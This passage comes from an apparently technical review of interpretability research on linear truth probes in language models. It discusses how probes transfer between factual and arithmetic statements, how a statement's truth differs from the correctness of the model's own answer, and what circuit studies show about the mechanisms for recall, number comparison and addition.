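It also raises a doubt about the score of 1.0. After "Answer:", the model is about to reply, and its activation probably encodes that reply. A probe trained on equations could learn to detect an upcoming "yes", which would also work on city facts and any other questions the model answers correctly. Marks and Tegmark's probes don't have this problem, because they read the activation at the end of the statement itself.

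The control experiments fit this suspicion. Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with unrelated words ("Green table running bright.") or with "Read the following sentence.", and kept "Answer:" at the end. Transfer then looked much as it did with no prompt. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer", the directions were close to those learned without an instruction. Changing the final colon to a full stop made almost no difference.

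The transfer therefore requires both a question about correctness and a cue to answer it. We would expect this if the shared direction represents a prepared reply, but a model might also evaluate truth more thoroughly when it has to answer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train a probe in the same format on a question unrelated to truth, such as whether a sentence contains a colour word. If that probe also separated true city facts from false ones, the perfect transfer would be only weak evidence that the shared direction represents truth.

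The score of 0.96 without instructions is better evidence than the higher score, because most of this criticism doesn't apply when the model has no question to answer.

The improvement also depends on the model. In the two Llama models, instructions mainly helped probes trained on equations to work on simple city facts. In the two Gemma models, the instructions mainly helped probes trained on counting statements.

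### From facts to number comparisons

A truth probe trained on numbers can work on facts even if one trained on facts fails on numbers, as the two-dimensional example shows. The best evidence on transfer from facts to numbers comes from an appendix to *Truth is Universal*, which uses Marks and Tegmark's number comparison sets to test classifiers trained only on recalled facts. The training statements covered six topics, such as cities, inventors and animals, and half of them were negated. The activations came from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

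The paper's own method describes an activation as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for one with "not". Least squares gives the general truth direction $t_G$ and the direction $t_P$, which reverses with "not". The classifier then uses the activation's position along $t_G$, together with a second direction that shows whether the statement is negated, so that it can adjust the cut-off.

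| Test set | The paper's method | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than | 98% ± 1 | 90% ± 15 |
| Smaller than | 99% ± 1 | 92% ± 11 |

These are means and standard deviations over 30 training runs, each on a different random sample of the facts. A classifier that had learned only which cities are in which countries couldn't have produced these results, and one that detected whether the first number is bigger would have failed on one of the two sets.

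The logistic regression results varied widely between runs. No run can score above 100%, so a standard deviation of 15 points around a mean of 90% implies that some runs scored about 75% or lower. All of these runs trained on the same kinds of facts, so evidently many directions separate facts about equally well but differ in how well they separate comparisons. If a single fact-trained probe fails on numbers, the failure may be due to the particular direction that training produced.

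The comparisons separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, so Llama-3-8B apparently represents neither set as negated. The formula above has the same form as the simple model for comparisons, with $t_G$ in place of $v$ and $t_P$ in place of $u$. If Llama-3-8B represented "smaller" as a kind of "not larger", the comparisons would also separate along $t_P$, in opposite orders for the two sets.

The larger-than and smaller-than sets therefore separate in the same order along $t_G$ in an 8B model, whereas Marks and Tegmark's plots of LLaMA-2-13B show them separating in opposite orders. The two findings are compatible because whether the first number is bigger can dominate a PCA plot, while projecting onto $t_G$, a direction chosen from facts, removes most of what is specific to numbers. LLaMA-2-13B may also have the common component, hidden in the plots by a larger one.

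These results are for comparisons, and equations would be a harder test. Layer 12 would probably be a poor choice for that test, because probes trained on one-operation equations reach an AUROC of only about 0.65 at that layer in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

### How universal is the direction?

The word "universal" in the title of *Truth is Universal* refers partly to generality across models. A two-dimensional subspace containing $t_G$ and $t_P$ also appears in versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2. The paper limits the claim to those two dimensions and allows that other kinds of statement may reveal more structure, which could differ between models.

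There is slight evidence of such structure in statements joined by "and" or "or". After $t_G$ and $t_P$ were removed from the activations, a new direction trained on plain and negated city statements no longer worked on other topics. When the training data also included city statements joined by "and", the new direction did work on joined statements about other topics. Models may therefore represent the truth of combined facts partly along separate directions. These directions account for little of the truth-related variance, and $t_G$ separates true from false well for most joined statements without them.

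Poulis and colleagues object that the two-dimensional subspace depends on the layer. They regard it as a passing stage in the model's processing because $t_P$ dominates in the early layers and then fades. This objection doesn't affect the result for comparisons, which relies on $t_G$, the direction that strengthens in later layers.

They conclude more broadly that how widely a truth direction generalizes depends on the layer, the prompt and the difficulty of the task. For numbers, their evidence supports a division between easy and hard statements better than one between computed and recalled statements.

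Training on more varied data might help a direction generalize to new datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Pooling two comparison sets, or plain and negated facts, is a small-scale version of this approach.

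*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* goes further and argues that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that there is no general direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance at detecting answers that the model had changed to please a user, but a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. A general direction therefore existed, but the probes trained on narrower data had not found it.

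The paper's evidence that general and specific directions coexist is more relevant to numbers. The researchers trained a probe on all their datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another, repeating this until they had five general directions. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, and finally looked for directions that worked for only one dataset.

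Logical truth, the type closest to computation, differed slightly from the other types. The first general direction was 85% accurate on logical statements, its lowest score on any dataset. The researchers then extracted three directions shared by logical, definitional, empirical and fictional truth, and six more shared by all of these except logical truth. A model mostly recalls definitions, facts about the world and facts about novels, and these three types seem to have more in common with one another than with logic, although all four share several directions.

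This fits the results for numbers quite well, but only as an analogy, because the logical set contains both computed and recalled truths. The researchers also chose how many directions to extract at each stage, so the counts of three and six don't measure how much the types share.

Directions specific to logic remained after all of this removal. They classified logical statements accurately but were close to chance on everything else. So a model can have one truth direction that works for both logic and facts and another that works only for logic. A probe trained only on logical statements will usually find a mixture of the two.

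The general directions may matter less to a model's behavior than directions specific to one dataset. In a steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers shifted activations at layer 15 while the model answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Dataset-specific directions raised this relative log-probability by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

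Both effects are tiny, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 1.05. The general direction also came partly from the data on pleasing users, which could explain why it did harm on factual questions. Marks and Tegmark's number directions had far larger effects, but their models were labelling statements as true or false, which is much closer to what the probes were trained to do.

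## The truth of a statement and the correctness of the model's own answer

A language model may label "37 + 15 = 53" false when given the equation, yet write "53" when asked for 37 + 15. Many studies of probes and mathematics test the probes on answers the model wrote itself, rather than on statements researchers gave it. These studies report much worse transfer between facts and mathematics than studies of given statements do.

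A statement's truth label depends only on the statement, so "37 + 15 = 53" is false whichever model reads it. To label answer correctness, researchers ask the model a question and check its answer. The question "What is 37 + 15?" therefore gets the label "correct" for a model that writes 52 and "incorrect" for a model that writes 53.

When a model writes 53, it completes the text "37 + 15 = 53", so the statement is labelled false and the answer is labelled incorrect. The false examples come from different sources, however. Poulis and colleagues made theirs by shifting the correct result at random, while in a set of model answers, the model produced every wrong result itself. A probe for correctness can also read an activation from before the model has answered, when there is no statement to be true or false.

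*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses two linear probes, one trained to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model picks. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate, and the probe for the right option was consistently more accurate than the model. The activations therefore contained information about right answers that the model didn't give.

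### Reading a sum before the model writes it

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used probes to look for both the model's answer and the correct answer in the same activation. They asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to add pairs of three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000, and read the activation at the equals sign. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the next token is the hundreds digit, and the probes predict only that digit.

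This restriction is fairly minor. Gemma got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of those. Because errors are rare, Sun and colleagues built a set of 800 sums balanced between right and wrong answers, and trained their probes on 70% of it.

In the deeper layers, the activations for different digits were arranged roughly in a circle. One of the probes therefore reads an angle:

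$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(w_1^\top x,\ w_2^\top x), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned directions that define a plane, $\theta$ is the activation's angle in that plane, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted digit. The other probes were a small neural network, a logistic regression with a separate weight vector for each digit, and a linear regression that predicts the digit as a single number.

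All except the linear regression predicted the model's own digit with about 92% accuracy in the last few of Gemma's 26 layers. When Sun and colleagues trained them on the right digit instead, they again exceeded 90%. On this balanced set, a probe that only read the model's output would get the right digit about half the time, so the activations must contain something more. (The failure of the linear regression doesn't mean that a linear probe can't read the digits, because the logistic regression is linear too. It means that the digits don't lie in order along a line.)

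Sun and colleagues then trained detectors to predict whether the model's digit would be right. One kind compares the outputs of two probes and reports an error if they disagree. Another is a single neural network trained directly on the labels "right" and "wrong". Most detectors were more than 90% accurate, and the best reached 95.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar for Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights.

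On ordinary sums, the same detectors would raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time for both correct and incorrect answers. Out of 10,000 sums, Gemma gets about 104 wrong, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags about 495 of the 9,896 correct answers, so only one in six flagged answers is wrong.

The detectors also worked on sums that were part of word problems. Sun and colleagues took addition problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, gave them new three-digit numbers, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on plain sums were about 85% accurate on these steps. When Gemma wrote its reasoning freely, the best detector, trained on sums of numbers with up to five digits, was 72% accurate.

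### Is the probe doing the addition?

If a probe finds the right digit when the model writes a wrong one, the model may have computed the right total and failed to use it. But the probe may instead have learned to add the two numbers in the activation. To distinguish these explanations, Sun and colleagues trained neural-network probes to read the digits of both numbers at layer 5. These probes were 88% to 100% accurate, depending on the digit, yet the right total only became readable in much deeper layers. They argue that a probe that could add would have found the total at layer 5.

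This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. The few errors in reading the numbers can't explain the failure at layer 5. If those errors were independent, all six digits would be read correctly about 78% of the time, so a probe that read them equally well and then added perfectly would be correct at least that often.

But the comparison is weak evidence about what a probe could do with a later activation. The layers in between may convert the two numbers into a form that is much easier to add. For example, an activation might contain the total of the two hundreds digits in one place and the carry from the tens in another. A probe could learn to combine them even if the model failed to. Training on only 560 sums also limits what a probe can learn at layer 5, where it would have to work out both the total and the carry.

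Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result than that they recover a clean copy of the right answer. On their account, the model doesn't fully use this information in its output.

The high accuracies for the model's digit, the right digit and the presence of an error are also not independent findings. If Gemma's wrong digits are usually off by one in a predictable direction, a probe can find the right digit by reading the model's digit and shifting it by one when there are signs of an error. Those signs might come from features of difficult sums, such as a carry into the hundreds, rather than from a stored right answer.

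A stricter test would leave certain combinations of digits out of the probe's training data. For example, researchers could leave out every sum that adds numbers whose hundreds digits are 3 and 4, then test the probe on those sums. The training data would still include many other sums with totals in the 700s, so a probe that reads a finished result should still work. A probe that has learned how particular digits combine should do worse.

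It is also unclear whether the model can use the information. Sun and colleagues used a detector to flag steps in the word problems and asked Gemma to redo them. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best wording of the request, Gemma fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. We might expect it to fix more if the right total were readily available to it, although a second attempt may repeat the same faulty calculation.

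### Models fine-tuned to answer wrongly

When a model makes an ordinary mistake, it is hard to know whether it ever had the right answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) avoided this problem by introducing "quirky" models, which are fine-tuned to answer wrongly in some contexts. If such a model answers a question correctly in other contexts, its wrong answer to that question isn't due to ignorance. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the right answers from the activations even when the models' outputs were wrong.

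This separates knowledge from output more cleanly than Gemma's mistakes do, but a trained error may work differently from an accidental one. The mechanism may also differ between sums and facts. A model trained to give consistently wrong totals might first calculate the right total and then alter it, which would leave the right total in the activations, whereas it could name a wrong capital city without ever retrieving the right one. If a probe did better on sums than on facts in such models, that would therefore not show that models generally represent computed truths more clearly.

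### From factual questions to mathematics

Outside these special models, probes can predict the correctness of mathematical answers very well when they are trained on mathematics. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion weights give free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, and trained a linear probe on each. They found the strongest signal at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROC for two of the models on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and mathematical word problems.

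| Method | Mistral-7b-instruct, trivia | Mistral-7b-instruct, mathematics | Llama-3-8b-instruct, trivia | Llama-3-8b-instruct, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The method in the first row needs no probe. It uses logits, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities, and treats a low score as a sign of an error.

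Transfer between datasets was much weaker. Most scores were above 0.5, but Orgad and colleagues reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. No score could therefore fall below 0.5, and a reversed probe counted as a success. The probes rarely outperformed the logit method on a new dataset. They did, however, transfer between datasets that mainly require factual recall, such as trivia and questions about film roles.

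Orgad and colleagues found that transfer between trivia and mathematics was asymmetric, but they couldn't explain why. The two-dimensional example in the previous section makes this less surprising, because it showed that a direction learned on one dataset can work well on a second even when a direction learned on the second fails on the first.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found similar clusters with seven datasets and three models. Probes transferred between three sets of general factual questions, but not between those and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP. The cosine between two probes' directions was usually below 0.5, but it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another factual set. Pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (r = 0.59).

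"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these directions. In the main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, a cosine of 0.4 would be far above chance even if the activations varied in only about 100 dimensions. The correlation also leaves about 65% of the variation in transfer unexplained, so it only weakly supports the paper's claim that the angles cause the failures.

Azizian and colleagues also trained a single probe on all seven datasets, and it did only slightly worse than probes trained on each dataset separately. Adding together the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. We would expect this if the probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, because each would then barely interfere with the others. A probe's success on pooled datasets is therefore not enough to show that they share a common direction.

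The clusters don't match the division between recall and computation very well either. Probes for a set of biology questions, which mostly call for factual knowledge, were as isolated as those for mathematics. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared correctness directions from three multiple-choice sets in each of five models, and no cosine between them was above 0.31. The sets covered biology, general science and common misconceptions, so none was mainly arithmetic. If two kinds of factual question can have such different directions, a different direction for mathematics is weak evidence that calculation is special.

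### Simple sums and word problems

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained mass-mean probes on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, to predict whether its answer would be right. The table gives the range across six models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The middle column is for probes trained on trivia, and the last is for probes trained on the same kind of question as the test.

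| Test questions | Trained on trivia, AUROC | Trained on the same set, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.67–0.75 |
| The country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.71–0.81 |
| A notable person's birth year | 0.68–0.83 | 0.65–0.79 |
| The country that won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 | 0.64–0.78 |
| Simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") | 0.78–0.86 | 0.83–0.96 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.65–0.67 |

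In all six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, the probe trained on trivia did better on simple sums than on questions about Olympic medals, which only require recall. This is evidence against their conclusion that factual and arithmetic correctness may have distinct directions. The wording of the questions can't easily explain the result, because a classifier trained on the text embeddings of trivia questions from a separate model scored only 0.34 to 0.53 on the sums.

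The failure is specific to the word problems, where there was little signal for any probe to detect. Even probes trained on GSM8K reached only 0.65 to 0.67, where guessing seems to correspond to 0.50. A word problem takes several steps, and the model has not written any of them by the end of the question. Sun and colleagues' detectors did much better on adapted GSM8K problems because they read one addition at a time, just before its result.

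The choice of layer explains some of the low scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the layer in each model that worked best on trivia. Using the best layer for each test set instead raised the score for simple arithmetic in Llama 3.3 70B from 0.835 to 0.979. On GSM8K, the scores rose only to between 0.55 and 0.68.

### Difficulty, confidence and truth

A probe can predict correctness without representing whether any particular answer is true. It may detect that a question is hard, or that the model is unsure. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, the correctness direction seemed to track confidence more than truth. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" usually lay at the low end of this direction, below the questions it answered wrongly. For Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest scores were those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Some wrong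 answers also had high scores, including a birth year for the painter Kazimir Malevich that was one year off.

Questions are hard for different reasons in different subjects. Recall is harder when a name is obscure, a sum is harder with more digits or carries, and a word problem is harder with more steps. A probe trained on trivia that learned to recognise famous names would therefore be useless on GSM8K, even if the model represented the truth of facts and equations along the same direction.

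Researchers can remove most of the signal from difficulty when they design a set of statements, as Marks and Tegmark did by matching true and false statements about the same cities and numbers. But in a set of the model's own answers, the answers to difficult questions are mostly labeled "incorrect", so a probe trained on them is likely to learn difficulty.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. A probe that only detected hard questions couldn't tell answers to the same question apart, yet using the probe improved accuracy on trivia, mathematics and a test of gender bias. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error, including cases where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Choosing the most common answer always fails in those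 cases. For example, when asked how much more one person had paid for pencils than another, Mistral-7b-instruct gave the wrong answer of $16 in 29 attempts and the right answer of $80 in one.

Even a perfect reading of the model's judgement may predict its errors poorly. Suppose a model gets 200 sums wrong and, when shown its answers again, judges 60 of them false and 140 true. It judges all of its correct answers true. A truth probe that always matched these judgements would have an AUROC of

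$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

on the model's own answers, because the 140 mistakes would be tied with the correct answers. On equations with randomly chosen wrong results, which the model could easily reject, the same probe might score close to 1. The direction would be identical in both tests.

Probes for the correctness of a model's own answers can therefore transfer poorly even though probes for the truth of statements transfer well from number comparisons and one-operation equations to facts. Conversely, a probe trained on trivia that predicts whether a model will get a sum right may be detecting the model's confidence. If so, its success would not show that facts and sums share a truth direction.

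Researchers could compare the two targets by presenting a model's wrong answers to sums as finished equations in a new prompt, alongside random wrong answers of about the same size. If a truth probe trained on facts classified the random errors as false but the model's own errors as true, it would be tracking the model's mistaken judgement. If it classified both as false, the model would be representing its own answer as false after writing it.

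## Whether different mechanisms lie behind the two kinds of truth

A mechanism is the series of steps that leads to a result, together with the parts of the model that carry them out. Two different mechanisms could store their results along the same direction, so a probe's successful transfer between number statements and facts doesn't show that the model works out both kinds of truth in the same way.

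Researchers look for mechanisms by interfering with a model's parts. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that processes each position separately. A circuit is a set of these parts that can perform a task. To test whether a part belongs to a circuit, researchers often use patching, which swaps activations between two prompts, as Marks and Tegmark did with Chicago and Toronto.

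Most of these studies look at how a model continues unfinished text, such as "5 + 8 =". Truth probes are applied to finished statements, where the model also has to compare its own answer with the one given.

### Recalling a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". They tested a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last position to either the subject's name or the rest of the prompt, a few layers at a time.

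Blocking the name lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this damage came in earlier layers. Together with further tests, these results suggest three steps:

1. MLPs in the early layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name. For "Iron Man", the words that GPT-2 represents most strongly there include "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".
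2. The relation ("is owned by") reaches the end of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers pick out the information about the subject that fits the relation.

When Geva and colleagues switched off early MLPs in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words represented at the subject's name fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they switched off attention. Attention mattered more for picking out the answer. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer pointed most strongly to the model's final answer, compared with 31% for MLPs. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words represented at the subject's name, so the attention heads were doing more than copying the most prominent word.

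Recall has late steps as well as early ones. Some of GPT-2's attention heads store links between subjects and answers in their weights, and most of these heads are in layers 24 to 45. The steps also seem to differ between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs play a key role in storing facts in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention. If one study finds facts in one model's MLPs and another finds arithmetic in a different model's attention heads, the difference may come from the models rather than from how recall and arithmetic work.

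Judging a finished statement may take less computation than completing one. "The city of Paris is in France" already contains the answer. If the early layers have linked Paris to France, the Seine and the Eiffel Tower, the model can detect the link to France when it reaches that word, without having to select the country from among these associations.

This would explain why the truth of city facts seems to be readable so early, and why the early signal is unreliable. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain city facts in Llama-3.1-8B were almost perfect on those facts from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 the same probes ranked nearly all negated facts the wrong way round. The association between Paris and France is just as strong in "The city of Paris is not in France".

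### Comparing two numbers

The best-known study of comparison, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), used a much smaller model, the 12-layer GPT-2 small. The model was given prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which a number above 32 should complete. On average, it gave valid endings 82 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

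Hanna and colleagues patched individual paths between parts of the model to find which ones mattered. Attention heads in the middle layers carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and the MLPs in the last four layers raise the probability of later years. In one MLP, the summed outputs of the ten most important neurons roughly perform the comparison, though no single neuron they examined does all of it. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received a year ending in 01, the model kept 89.5% of its original performance.

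The circuit also worked on related prompts, such as one about a price range. But GPT-2 small failed on "1732 is smaller than 17", where it used entirely different parts of the network and always repeated the first number. It also wrongly used its greater-than circuit on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and predicted a year that was too late.

Even a circuit described in this much detail doesn't show whether the model computes the answer. Hanna and colleagues point out that the MLPs could contain a memorised list of the numbers above 32, which the model looks up when the attention heads pass on the start year. They place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and generalisation.

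A newer study gives a more complete account in a more capable model. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, for the maximum of two numbers. The model represents the size of each number along a direction. An attention head in layer 14 then copies the first number to the position of the second, which gives

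$$x = f_1(y_1)\,d_1 + f_2(y_2)\,d_2$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert each number into a distance along its direction. On this plane, a straight line separates the cases where the first number is bigger from those where the second is.

The model compares two numbers in stages. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of numbers, and some of them compare the two numbers within such a range. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a comparison that works over the full range of numbers. The outcome of this comparison is represented along a single direction, and changing the activation along that direction changes the model's answer.

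This direction represents which number is larger, not whether a statement is true. When Hindupur and colleagues took activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 and patched them into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The patch had carried over the information that the first number was larger, but not the number 60. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements can learn this feature instead of truth. To judge "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four", the model would also have to combine the result of the comparison with the word "smaller", which it doesn't need to do when it only has to name the larger number.

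The two numbers in each prompt had different first digits and were at least ten apart, so the study doesn't cover close comparisons. It shows that these parts are enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs them, since other parts might perform the same function if researchers removed these.

A model can also represent the sizes of numbers well and still compare them badly, so finding those sizes with a probe doesn't identify the mechanism that compares them. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* used a linear probe to recover numbers from the activations of several small models, with a typical error of about 2.3% on simple synthetic text. When asked to compare the same numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, the models were right only 50% to 70% of the time.

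### A comparison that needs memory

Some comparisons use both recalled and given information. To decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, a model reads the numbers in the prompt but has to recall how a centimetre compares with a metre. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models on such questions. They measured how close each comparison was by

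$$M = \log_{10}\frac{r_1}{r_2} + \log_{10}\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number part is about 1.96 and the unit part is −2, so $M$ is −0.04. The second length is longer, but only just.

Accuracy was high when $M$ was far from zero and dropped sharply near it. A model that converted both lengths to metres with a little error would show the same drop, so Sasaki and colleagues checked what predicted the model's preferences in the close cases. For Qwen3-4B on metric lengths, $M$ explained only about 2% of the variation in these preferences, while two simple cues, which number is bigger and which unit is bigger, explained 76%. The model seems to weigh these cues against each other instead of converting the lengths exactly.

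Interventions supported this account. When Sasaki and colleagues replaced the parts of the activations that represented the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, the models' answers shifted accordingly. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second quantity, where the models apparently combine information from the prompt and from memory into one decision. A model therefore doesn't necessarily have separate mechanisms for statements that use memory and statements that use given numbers.

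### Adding two numbers

Addition finishes at a later layer than reading the numbers. Sun and colleagues' probes could read both three-digit numbers at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. When they plotted the model's activations at the equals sign, the activations grouped by the first digit of the total at layer 25 (the second-to-last layer if the first is layer 1), but not at layer 15. This fits earlier research that attributes the results of arithmetic to late MLPs.

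There are two main accounts of what happens in between. According to Sasaki and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) argued that models combine many simple rules, such as rules about the range of the result or its remainder after division. According to Hindupur and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argued that models place numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry.

The two accounts may be compatible. Ten points spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle can represent the last digits. The digit 7 is then at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, which is the same position on the circle as 72 degrees, where 2 is. A unit that responds to results ending in 2 could respond directly to this position, and to a researcher it would look like a simple rule about last digits.

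Comparing numbers requires a representation in which larger numbers lie further along in one direction. A circle can't provide this because it has no start or end. Qwen2.5-7B's activations for numbers lie on a curve, but its comparisons mostly use a straight direction through that curve. Addition and comparison may therefore use different parts of the same representation, so even two kinds of computed truth can have different mechanisms.

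### Checking a finished sum

Of the studies here, *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the task in truth probing. The researchers gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights short word problems with worked solutions, and asked them whether each solution was valid. A solution might read "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, the final answer, or both.

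To find the circuit, they used a fast approximation of patching that estimates how much each connection between parts of the model affects the choice between "valid" and "invalid". For each wording of the problem, between 100 and 900 connections, fewer than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuits for the two places where an error could occur shared 49 connections, nearly all of the smaller circuit.

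The circuits relied on attention heads that respond when the digits in the equation match those in the final answer, which the paper calls consistency heads. They can catch the error in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", but not the one in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", where the same wrong number appears twice. Qwen-2.5-1.5B detected only about 12% of errors of this second kind, although it always gave the right result when asked to complete the equation.

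The model's consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, but a linear probe could read the correct result only in the higher layers, so the model computed the sum too late to check it. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore added the layer 22 activation at the first digit of the stated result to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on the matching errors rose by around 81% (presumably percentage points), and the model stayed about as good at catching errors in the equation alone.

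This is good evidence that checking and calculating involve different parts of these models. But the checking circuit doesn't explain how a model judges "37 + 15 = 52", because a bare equation has no second statement of the answer for the consistency heads to compare. The sums also used only single-digit numbers, with results between 10 and 19, so the models may have remembered the answers.

### From depth to mechanism

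The main argument for separate mechanisms is that probes can read the truth of city facts in earlier layers than the truth of equations. If a probe can read a truth as soon as the model has worked it out, the model works out the two kinds at different layers. Each layer has its own weights, so different parts of the model would be doing the work, and therefore different mechanisms.

The argument starts from a real difference, but that difference doesn't separate recalled truths from computed ones. Number comparisons are computed, if anything in these test sets is, yet the fact-trained classifier in *Truth is Universal* sorted them almost perfectly at layer 12 of 32. At that layer in a closely related model, one-operation equations are still hard to decode.

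Sentence length can't explain why equations come later than city facts, because "37 + 15 = 52" is shorter than "The city of Paris is in France". Difficulty is a more serious problem, because a weak signal can look like a late one. Suppose that the truth of facts and the truth of equations both start to appear at layer 5. Let $d$ be the distance between the average probe scores for true and false statements, divided by the spread within each group. For normally distributed scores,

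$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

so an AUROC of 0.9 requires $d$ to be about 1.8. If $d$ grows by 0.6 per layer for facts, the probe reaches 0.9 at around layer 8. If it grows by 0.1 per layer for equations, the probe doesn't get there until around layer 23. The model started on both at the same depth, but one signal was six times weaker. The gradual rise that Poulis and colleagues found for one-operation equations looks more like this than like a mechanism that switches on late.

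Reading only the last token, as Poulis and colleagues did, can also make truth seem to appear later than it does. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' circuits, most of the important connections were at the final number in the middle layers, and a smaller group at the end of the prompt passed the result on in higher layers. A probe at the last token would have placed the check in a later layer than the one where it happened. The same could happen with Qwen2.5-7B, which determines the result of a comparison at the second number and uses it further on.

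A probe can seem to detect the truth of city facts earlier than it really does, because the early signal's relation to truth reverses in statements with "not". Probes therefore detect truth earlier for city facts than for equations, but the gap is smaller than it looks.

Even if the truth of equations does emerge in later layers, the reason may be only that the model has to compute the sum first. An attention head can use only what earlier layers have produced. If the total of 37 and 15 becomes available at the equals sign after layer 20, no later token can use it before layer 21, so the truth of the equation has to appear late, whatever mechanism compares the total with 52.

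A check in layer 10, though, happens there whether or not the total is ready, which is why the models in *The Validation Gap* missed matching errors. If one set of parts checks both facts and equations, it must be in the later layers. The model could then have all the information it needs about Paris early on and still check the statement at the same depth as an equation. Alternatively, different parts could perform the same kind of check in several layers. Whether to call that one mechanism or two is partly a matter of definition.

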